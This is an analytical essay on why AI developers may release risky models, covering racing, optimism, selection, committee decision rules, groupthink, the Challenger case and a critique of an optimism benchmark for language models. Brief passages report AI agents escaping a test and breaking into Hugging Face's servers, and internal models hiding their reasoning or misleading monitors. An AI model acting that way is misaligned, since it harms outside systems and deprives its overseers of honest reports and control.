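Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, a team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, and if e is 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

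If every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader sets its safety level, s, to Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, where e is the enmity between teams. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), so it does this as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and causes a disaster 60% of the time. If its lead halves, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

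The percentages are artificial, but no team in the model underestimates the danger. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Giving teams better information about one another's capabilities can too, because a leader that knows its lead is small will cut safety to protect it. Unlike a team in the model, a real company may not know whether cutting a safety test would save it any time.

### A personal gain from launching

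The person who approves a release may gain a promotion, a better reputation or a higher price for her shares. If the developer counts all harm to others in full, a private benefit of 6.3, about 2% of the loss in a disaster, is enough to make her prefer the full release. If she gives the overall outcome only a tenth of that weight, a benefit of 0.63 is enough.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one, and calling off the project would badly damage their career. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career, a 1% risk to it matters to them only a tenth as much as losing their career would, so they go ahead. They would stop only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times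 as much as their career.

Customers can reason the same way. In another of the essay's examples, someone hires an AI lawyer for $100 instead of a human for $10,000, although they believe that such systems are gradually taking power from people. Their contribution to that harm is tiny, so they would not pay thousands of dollars to avoid it, and they may expect everyone else to use the system anyway.

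This explanation is plausible because it assumes only ordinary selfishness, but some staff have acted against their apparent interests. Coxon gave up his job, and Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a launch, so it is weak evidence of how a person would decide if the release depended on them.

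### Who founds and joins an AI company

A company can also be too optimistic without any wishful thinking by the people in it. Suppose half of the people who might start an AI company think the chance of the −300 outcome is 0.5%, and the other half think it is 5.5%. The average of their estimates, 3%, is correct. The first half value the full release at 6.08, above the staged release, and the second half value it at −9.12. If only people who favour a full release start companies, all the founders will put the chance at 0.5%. An outsider who knew the true risk would calculate a degree of optimism (α) of 2.5% for these founders, even though none of them had distorted their beliefs.

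Van den Steen described this mechanism in *Rational Overoptimism* (2004). When people start with different beliefs, each chooses the action that looks best to them, so they tend to choose actions whose chances of success they overestimate.

The same thing can happen to one developer with several models to choose from. Suppose she has five, each with a true risk of 3%, and her tests independently put each at either 0.5% or 5.5% with equal probability. If she trusts the results and releases the model that looks safest, then in 31 cases out of 32 she will believe its risk is 0.5%.

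Anthropic's founders and most of its early employees seem to have worried that AI was unsafe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. But someone who fears AI will usually join a company that builds it only if they expect that company to make things better, so selection may have made the staff optimistic about Anthropic rather than about AI.

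Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, seems to fit that description. He thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he still works there. He also considers the risk from current models low, so he doesn't need unusual faith in the company to defend its current releases.

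The makeup of the company's staff may be changing. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and some recent hires may have come for the pay or the technology. When worried employees such as Coxon resign, the remaining staff are more optimistic on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Does taking part make the world safer?

Developers respond that a careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk. Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Lansing quotes the company's belief that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. The Business Times found a related argument in the prospectus, that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete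 on safety.

The case for taking part depends on how other companies would behave without Anthropic. Anthropic's August risk report cannot settle whether that case is right, because the claims in its misalignment assessment concern only harm from Anthropic's own models. If Anthropic's launch carried a 2% risk and a careless rival's carried 3%, Anthropic would lower the total risk only by preventing the rival's launch more than two thirds of the time, or by persuading rivals to be more careful.

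There is some evidence of persuasion. Google gave Carbon to cyber defenders first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview six months earlier. Google may have been copying Anthropic, responding to the US government or reaching the obvious conclusion by itself.

But every company can make the same argument, and each can sincerely believe it is the most careful, though at most one can be right. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of this argument, and in doing so added a strong competitor to the race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding a competitor can make a disaster more likely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

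In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another critic objects that Anthropic once committed to sounding the alarm if alignment looked very hard, but has never made clear how it would decide to stop. This objection seems stronger to me than the complaint that rivals make the same argument, because a bet on being the safest company needs some result that would count as losing.

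The belief that one's own company is the safest is also prone to wishful thinking, because it is flattering and profitable and outsiders can hardly check it. Someone can hold this belief while accurately estimating the danger of AI in general, so surveys about AI catastrophe would not detect this wishful thinking.

### Telling belief from incentive

A researcher could ask staff at every company how likely a catastrophe would be if each company in turn were the first to build superintelligence. If the staff of each company rated their own employer safest, staff at most companies would have to be wrong. The cause could be wishful thinking, or it could be selection, with people joining the company they already thought safest. To tell these apart, the researcher would also need to survey people before they were hired. Limited liability, competition and private benefit would not explain the result,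 because none of them requires a false belief.

Rewards for accuracy would discourage people from adjusting their answers for public effect. A common method is to pay a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. But this gives people little incentive to be accurate about rare events. With a maximum reward of $10,000, someone who believes the risk is 3% loses only $4 on average by saying 1%.

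People have more reason to answer honestly when asked about more common events, such as whether testers will break a safeguard within six months. But an α of 2.1%, which is enough to change the release decision, would shift a 50% estimate only to about 49%. A researcher would need nearly 9,000 independent outcomes to distinguish the two estimates.

Asking staff to put a price on a risk could reveal more about their beliefs than asking them for a probability. A company could offer staff a $100,000 bonus that they forfeit if a model causes a serious incident within two years, and ask how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Someone indifferent to risk would accept as little as $97,000 if they believed the chance of an incident was 3%, but would want at least $99,000 if they believed it was 1%. The bonus would be a more sensitive test of beliefs than the homes that bankers bought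 before 2008, because it depends only on whether the incident happens. People who dislike risk would accept less, so the researcher would also need to offer them a similar bonus tied to an event with known odds to measure that effect.

Equity grants offer another way to distinguish optimism from private benefit, because shareholders have a reason to want the company's models to be safe. If the same employees become less worried about risk after a grant, without learning anything new, optimism is the likely cause. If their risk estimates stay the same but they become more eager to launch, private benefit is more likely. Grants often accompany promotions, which bring new information, so the best test would give shares to randomly chosen employees and cash of equal value to the rest.

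Nolan reports that, according to Marks, at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if owning shares made people complacent, one would expect them to be less concerned. But they may also know more about the danger, which could hide such a bias.

The table applies each explanation to a developer who currently prefers the full release.

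| Explanation | Her private estimate of the risk | After a surprise equity grant | If her maximum loss rises from 50 to 150 | If a rival verifiably gives up its risky launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (α = 3%) | Too low | Estimate may fall | Full release | Full release |
| Limited liability | Accurate | Estimate unchanged | Staged release | Full release |
| Competition | Accurate | Estimate unchanged | Full release, if she already counts all the harm | Staged release |
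| Winner-take-all market | Accurate | Estimate unchanged | Full release, if she already counts all the harm | Full release, if she is still behind |
| Private benefit | Accurate | Estimate unchanged, keener to launch | Full release, unless she pays personally | Full release |
| Selection | Too low, even before joining | Estimate unchanged | Full release | Full release |

A change in liability would help distinguish a wishful developer from one with limited liability only if the company itself judged how likely it was to pay. Compulsory insurance would make both more cautious. Suppose an insurer knows the true odds, covers all the harm and charges its expected cost, which is 9 for the full release and 0.2 for the staged one. Even with an α of 3%, the wishful developer then values the full release at −1.3 and the staged release at 4.8. She believes the disaster is impossible, but the premium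 depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Compulsory insurance would be a good remedy if insurers could afford to offer it, but Anthropic's filing gives reason to doubt that they could.

A developer's response to a riskier rival is the best evidence for telling competition apart from censored beliefs. When a rival becomes more likely to cause a disaster, a developer with accurate beliefs who thinks she can displace it has more reason to choose the full release. Burgh and Melo's wishful developer may instead switch to the staged release in response to a rival's risk that she cannot prevent. To test this, a researcher could describe rivals of varying recklessness to a company's staff, state whether the company's own launch would stop them, and ask which release the staff would approve.

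## Does the model still work when many people decide?

Burgh and Melo's model has a single decision-maker, so it can describe each member of a company's staff but not how staff who disagree about a release reach one decision. In the three-option example, the same five people can choose either release, depending on how they vote. A company can also overlook a disaster that none of its staff would have overlooked if they had decided alone.

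### One committee, four decision rules

Suppose five people sit on a release committee. They share the same prior but have different degrees of optimism (α).

| Member | α | Value of full release | Value of staged release | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | −1.52 | 4.75 | Staged |
| Ben | 1% | 1.49 | 5 | Staged |
| Chloe | 3% | 7.71 | 5 | Full |
| Dan | 3% | 7.71 | 5 | Full |
| Eve | 5% | 7.79 | 5 | Full |

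If the five members take a majority vote, the full release wins by three to two. If they average their valuations, the staged release wins by 4.95 to 4.64, because Ana thinks the full release is worse by 6.27 while Eve thinks it is better by only 2.79. Ana or Ben will block the full release if any member can veto it, and Chloe, Dan or Eve will launch it if any member can do so alone.

Each member prefers the full release if her α is above about 2.1%. The member with the middle α therefore decides a majority vote, the least optimistic member decides if anyone can veto, and the most optimistic decides if anyone can launch. An outsider who knew only the committee's average α, 2.4%, would predict a full release. The committee does choose that by majority vote, but not when it averages its members' valuations.

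Averaging also has a weakness, since it relies on honest answers. Eve could tip the result by claiming that the full release is worth 9.4 to her instead of 7.79, but exaggerating would not help her in a vote.

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared rules like these in a 1986 paper on the architecture of economic systems. They called an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy if any of several units can approve it alone. Polyarchies accept more bad projects but reject fewer good ones. The people in their model make honest mistakes, so these errors can occur without wishful thinking.

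Suppose five unbiased reviewers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a release, and their errors are independent. If one approval is enough, they will let a bad release through 41% of the time. This falls to 0.9% with a majority vote and 0.001% if all five must approve. But requiring unanimity would also block 41% of good releases, which may be acceptable when a bad release can do far more harm than a delay.

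The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the danger of the one-approval rule the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits tends to act. The curse also applies between companies. If five developers have similar models, the most optimistic can release its own even if the other four have strict internal vetoes.

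These percentages depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If they all want the launch to succeed and read the same ambiguous test results, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where their mistakes are always the same, every rule lets a bad release through 10% of the time. A veto helps only if at least one person who holds it does not share the mistake.

### How averaging treats the worst outcomes

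A single wishful thinker gives no weight to the worst α share of outcomes and equal weight to the rest. The committee's average weight instead rises in steps as outcomes improve. The worst 1% of outcomes get 20% of their proper weight, because only Ana counts them. The next two percentage points get 40%, because Ben counts them too. The two after that get 81%, and all better outcomes get 102%.

The α that a researcher would infer from the committee's average belief therefore depends on how likely the disaster is.

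| True chance of disaster | Committee's average belief | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

The committee would put the chance of a 1% risk at 0.2%, which could be enough to stop a release if the harm were very large. But a researcher who measured α on a 10% risk would predict that the committee ignores the 1% risk completely.

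In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) studied the cautious counterpart of this average. He mixed downside CVaRs, also called expected shortfalls, that cover different shares of the worst outcomes. Any such mixture can serve as a measure of risk, and it gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. The committee's average instead gives better outcomes at least as much weight as worse ones.

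Acerbi also pointed out that some investors will want to give weight to every part of the distribution, because a single expected shortfall is unaffected by differences outside the share it averages. For the same reason, one unbiased member, such as Ana, can change a wishful committee's decision. Suppose her four colleagues all have an α of 3%. Averaging the five valuations then favours the full release, by 5.87 to 4.95. But if the disaster were worse than about −453, Ana's low valuation of the full release would pull its average below that of the staged release. Without her, the average would favour the full release however bad the disaster was.

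Even a person with little weight in the decision can stop a release if the possible loss is large enough. If Ana had only a thousandth of the total weight, she would still stop the full release once the loss exceeded about 90,000. Under a majority vote, she would be outvoted four to one however large the loss.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Committee members may also disagree about the prior and about how much the harm matters. Suppose one director thinks the chance of the −300 outcome is 0.5% and counts all of the harm. Another thinks the chance is 5.5% but counts only a tenth of any harm. As before, any change in the probability of disaster is matched by an equal and opposite change in the probability of +4.

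| | Believed chance of disaster | Loss counted | Value of full release | Value of staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | 0.5% | 300 | 6.08 | 4.75 |
| Second director | 5.5% | 30 | 5.73 | 4.93 |
| Average of their beliefs and of their values | 3% | 165 | 2.53 | 4.84 |

Both directors want the full release, but a company that averaged their probabilities and separately averaged their values would choose the staged release.

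Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem is general. No method that combines members' beliefs separately from their values can guarantee that it will respect every unanimous preference, unless one person's probabilities always prevail. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group with consistent probabilities and values of its own can follow every unanimous preference only by adopting one member's preferences.

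These theorems don't apply if the members agree on either the probabilities or the values, because the group can then average the other. A company could also avoid their conclusion by dropping the rule that it must follow unanimous preferences. That seems sensible to me in the example, because the two directors agree only by coincidence. The first would be horrified by the second's values, and the second thinks the first is badly wrong about the risk.

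A veto would not help in this case, since neither director would use it. Both theorems are about people who maximise expected utility, so the difficulty can arise without wishful thinking. A company that insists on unanimity and contains enough disagreement has no single set of beliefs, and so no definite level of optimism.

### Small tolerances add up

Companies also divide the search for dangers among teams. Suppose ten teams each study a different way a release could cause a disaster. Each failure has a probability of 0.5%, and each team ignores anything that unlikely. If at most one of the failures can happen, the teams together ignore a 5% chance of disaster. If the failures are independent, so that several could happen, the chance of at least one is 4.9%.

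Dividing a risk assessment among teams can reverse a release decision. Suppose the 3% chance of −300 consists of ten separate failures, each with a probability of 0.3% and each assessed by a different team. If each team has an α of 0.3%, it will report that its own failure cannot happen. A manager who believes all ten reports will value the full release at 7.71 and launch it. One person with the same α assessing the whole release would put the chance of disaster at 2.7%, value the release at −0.62 and reject it. Dividing the work therefore has the same effect as raising that person's α from 0.3% to 3%.

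Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, proved a related theorem about value-at-risk (VaR). A parent company divides a possible loss among its subsidiaries, and each must hold capital equal to its own VaR, which ignores a set share of its worst outcomes. The smallest total capital the parent can achieve is the VaR of the whole loss, calculated by ignoring the subsidiaries' combined share of worst outcomes. To reach that minimum, the parent assigns each subsidiary the entire loss in a separate event that is just unlikely enough for that subsidiary to ignore. With ten subsidiaries that each ignore 0.5%, a 5% chance of losing 300 requires no capital.

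Expected shortfall prevents this. If all ten subsidiaries had to average their worst 5% of outcomes, their combined capital could not fall below the parent's own figure of 300. Embrechts and colleagues also show that if any subsidiary uses VaR, the best division of the risk is fragile. In the example, if each event's probability turned out to be 0.6% instead of 0.5%, every subsidiary's VaR would jump from 0 to 300.

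Asking each team to be pessimistic about its probabilities may not be enough. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, extended the theorem to subsidiaries that are unsure of the probabilities and use the worst VaR from several candidate models. They found that the best way to divide the risk among the subsidiaries still fails to capture the tail risk.

Wishful thinkers can mislead one another further by making promises. A team with an α of 0.5% would promise another team 1,000 if a failure with a probability of 0.5% occurred, because it thinks the promise will cost nothing. The other team, whose own worst outcomes occur in other scenarios, would value the promise at about 5. Their combined valuation would rise by about 5 although the company's prospects had not changed, and a bigger promise would raise it further. In Embrechts and colleagues' framework,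 averages of the best outcomes fall into a class for which no best division exists, because another division can always make the total look better. Something similar could happen if a security team promised to contain any leak but made no preparations because it believed there would never be one.

The parent in the theorem splits up its risk on purpose. I know of no evidence that an AI developer does this, or that its teams ignore risks of 0.5%. But a company that assesses biological weapons, hacking and misalignment separately could get the same result by accident. It can avoid this by adding up the small probabilities before anyone rounds them down to zero.

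### When denial spreads

So far each person's optimism has been fixed. In *Groupthink*, Roland Bénabou (2013) asked when one person's refusal to face bad news makes colleagues more likely to refuse too. In his model, everyone sees the same news about a shared project and then decides whether to accept it or put it out of mind. Nobody has private information, and nobody gains from agreeing with others.

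In a numerical example, good news comes 90% of the time, and each person's work then adds 1 unit of value. After bad news, each person's work does 2 units of damage. Half of a person's payoff comes from her own work and half from the average of her colleagues' work, and working subtracts 0.1. She also feels hope or dread in advance, worth 0.8 times the payoff she expects. Putting bad news out of mind carries almost no penalty in itself.

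Suppose bad news arrives and her colleagues accept it and stop work. If she accepts it too, she gets 0. If she ignores it and carries on, she loses 1.1 from her own work and effort and gains 0.8 in hope, for a total of −0.3. She does better to accept the news.

Now suppose her colleagues ignore the news and carry on. If she accepts it, she loses 1 through their work and 0.8 in dread, for a total of −1.8. If she ignores it, she loses 2.1 from everyone's work and her own effort. But she expects the project to go fairly well, and this hope adds 0.56. (It would add more if she did not know that she tends to forget bad news.) Her total is −1.54, so she does better to ignore it too.

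The same people, with the same news, can therefore settle into realism or denial. Let q be the chance of good news, H and L the value of work after good and bad news, and d the share of a person's payoff that depends on colleagues. Bénabou shows that both cultures can last, for some strengths of hope and dread, if

(1 − q) × (H − L) < −d × L

In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 1. A person whose whole payoff depended on her own work would accept the bad news, because ignoring it would give her −1.3.

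Denial spreads only when it hurts other people. If colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm still does some good, as it might in a sports team, the bad news is less bad and easier to accept. Bénabou uses this difference to separate healthy morale from groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made popular in the 1970s.

The size of the disaster matters here, whereas a wishful thinker with censored beliefs can ignore it. If work after bad news did damage of 4 instead of 2, accepting the truth would give −3.6 and denial −3.7, so the shared denial would end. But Bénabou shows that worse news can also push a realistic group into denial if people's fates are closely tied, and the threat of extinction ties them about as closely as possible.

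The model also explains why people may not want to listen to a colleague who is right. If she reminds everyone of the bad news after they have done the work, the reminder replaces 0.56 of hope with 1.6 of dread and prevents none of the damage. They would rather she kept quiet, even though before the project began they would all have been better off with a rule protecting people like her. Bénabou gives this as a reason for organisations to protect whistle-blowers in advance.

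According to Bénabou, the enterprises most at risk use new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of causing disaster, and employ people who cannot easily leave. Frontier AI developers fit the first description well but the second less well, because good AI researchers can find other jobs. Leaving a company would not, however, protect them from a disaster that affects everyone.

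If managers' mistakes hurt workers much more than workers' mistakes hurt managers, the model predicts that realism or denial will spread from managers to workers.

### The space shuttle

Bénabou cites the official inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as striking evidence of groupthink. He had no formal study of motivated reasoning across a whole firm to draw on, so his evidence for companies comes from case studies and investigations. These are usually carried out after a disaster, so it is hard to know how many optimistic organisations came to no harm.

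The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

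The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but in Burgh and Melo's model a little optimism is enough to produce that gap. If the engineers' figure of 1% is the prior, an α of just under 1% reduces it to the managers' figure.

The flight record could not have settled the disagreement before Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, so their success was only slight evidence for the managers' estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a record more than 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

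Feynman suggested two possible reasons why the managers' figure was so low. They might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funding, or they might have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves a mistaken belief. Either way, the case is a poor fit for Bénabou's prediction about how beliefs spread, because the engineers had not adopted their managers' view. NASA launched anyway because the engineers, who had the accurate estimate, did not have the final say.

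### Dissent at AI companies

If the kind of denial Bénabou describes had spread through AI companies, we would expect staff to play down the danger, share their leaders' optimism and resent colleagues who warned about the danger. The evidence from late 2026 only partly fits this.

Many staff acknowledge the danger. In November, Mills reported that some insiders wanted their companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Insiders were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. These sources were willing to speak to a journalist, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

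The evidence about leaders conflicts. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. That resembles NASA, but Samuel Marks has said that more senior employees are more concerned. Both claims could be true, because a senior researcher is not necessarily an executive, and the companies may differ. An anonymous survey that recorded each person's rank could settle the matter. Neither claim is evidence that staff have simply taken on their leaders' optimism.

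Some critics have also been able to speak out. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", Marks and Hubinger publicly backed some of his claims while staying at Anthropic. A company in collective denial would hardly tolerate this. However, opposing a colleague's launch is harder than warning about AI in general, and it matters more for a release decision.

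OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October looks more like the silencing that Bénabou describes, but the company and the researchers disagree about what happened. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

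Korbak said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a serious incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests, and their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

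The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that strictly protects its secrets would dismiss people for revealing them, whatever the subject, but a company that wanted to silence critics might use the same policy as an excuse. It would help to know how OpenAI treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

The dismissals could affect other staff even if OpenAI's account is correct. The three researchers feared that the way the company had communicated about them had discouraged open disagreement. On the release committee, Ana and Ben would both veto the full release. If each had only a 50% chance of speaking up, independently of the other, the chance of a veto would fall from 100% to 75%, even though their beliefs about the danger had not changed. If each had a 20% chance, it would fall to 36%.

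Resignation has a similar drawback. Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they might do by leaving. A public resignation gives outsiders information they might not otherwise get. But if Ana left the committee and someone with an α of 3% replaced her, the average value of the full release would rise from 4.64 to 6.48, and the committee would choose it. Ben could still stop the launch if he had a veto.

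Bad news does seem to have reached the people in charge and had some effect. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These are the companies' own accounts, but a company gives up more by delaying training than by stating concern.

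### Responsible people, irresponsible company

A company can make a reckless release even if everyone who works on it would prefer a safer one. Suppose a launch needs ten engineers, all ten want a staged release, and the company can quickly replace up to three who refuse to help. If four refuse, the launch stops, but an engineer who refuses alone loses her job and changes nothing. So if each engineer expects the others to keep working, all ten will.

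These engineers already agree about the risk, so better estimates of it would not help them. They need a way to find out what their colleagues would do and to act together. An open letter can show them that they are not alone, but signing one doesn't commit anyone to refusing work.

Companies can also produce this result without anyone planning it. Managers may hire people who seem easy to work with, and those people may be less likely to object. A worried researcher may find her project short of staff and leave. Each team may know only about its part of the danger.

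This argument is easy to overuse, because a critic who finds no policy of ignoring safety concerns can always say that the real cause is more subtle. Many employees may sincerely support a risky release because they fear losing ground to less careful rivals. A confidential staff vote before a launch would help to separate these cases. If most staff opposed a release that went ahead, the company would have failed to act on their beliefs. If most supported it, the next question would be whether their beliefs were accurate.

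### AI models as advisers

Companies may increasingly ask AI models to help judge these risks. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will find ways to make future models safer. If models also help decide whether to release a new system, their biases matter as much as those of the people involved.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 language models on 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone will pass an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. To score a model, they subtracted the probability of success implied by its second answer from the probability it gave in its first:

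score = success − (100 − failure)

They called a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

I don't think these labels are right. The formula is the same as success + failure − 100, so it measures only whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100%. If a project has an even chance of success, a model that puts success at 70% and failure at 30% is too optimistic, but it scores 0. The paper's opening example of a distortion, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which would count as pessimism.

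A positive score shows that a model tends to give a higher probability to whichever outcome it is asked about. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average probability of about 57% and failure about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this model inflates both probabilities and is not simply optimistic. Sonnet gave about 43% and 49%, which add up to less than 100%, so it understated at least one of them.

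The results are still useful to anyone who asks a model about risk, because asking about both failure and success would reveal inconsistent estimates. GPT-5.4-mini's average estimate of failure would be about 56% if asked for directly, but only 43% if calculated by subtracting its estimate of success from 100%. All the models accurately repeated the true probability when the question stated it, so the inconsistency arises when they have to estimate. That resembles the experiments in which people showed more wishful thinking when the evidence was unclear, although a model's inconsistency needn't come from wishful thinking.

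Training can also change the scores. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw models with versions trained further to act as assistants. The score rose in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family and fell in all five from Alibaba's Qwen family. A developer could therefore change its own adviser's risk assessments without meaning to.

These results don't show how models judge a 3% chance of disaster, because the situations in the test had probabilities of roughly 20% to 80%. A better test would compare models' predictions of how often safeguards will fail with how often they actually fail. It should include rare failures and cover both the developer's own products and other companies'.

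A committee could also gain less from five AI advisers than from five independent reviewers, because copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If the five copies shared all their mistakes, a majority vote would let through 10% of bad releases, compared with 0.9% for independent reviewers. Mills also reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. An adviser that did this might estimate the risk correctly and still report that the release was safe.
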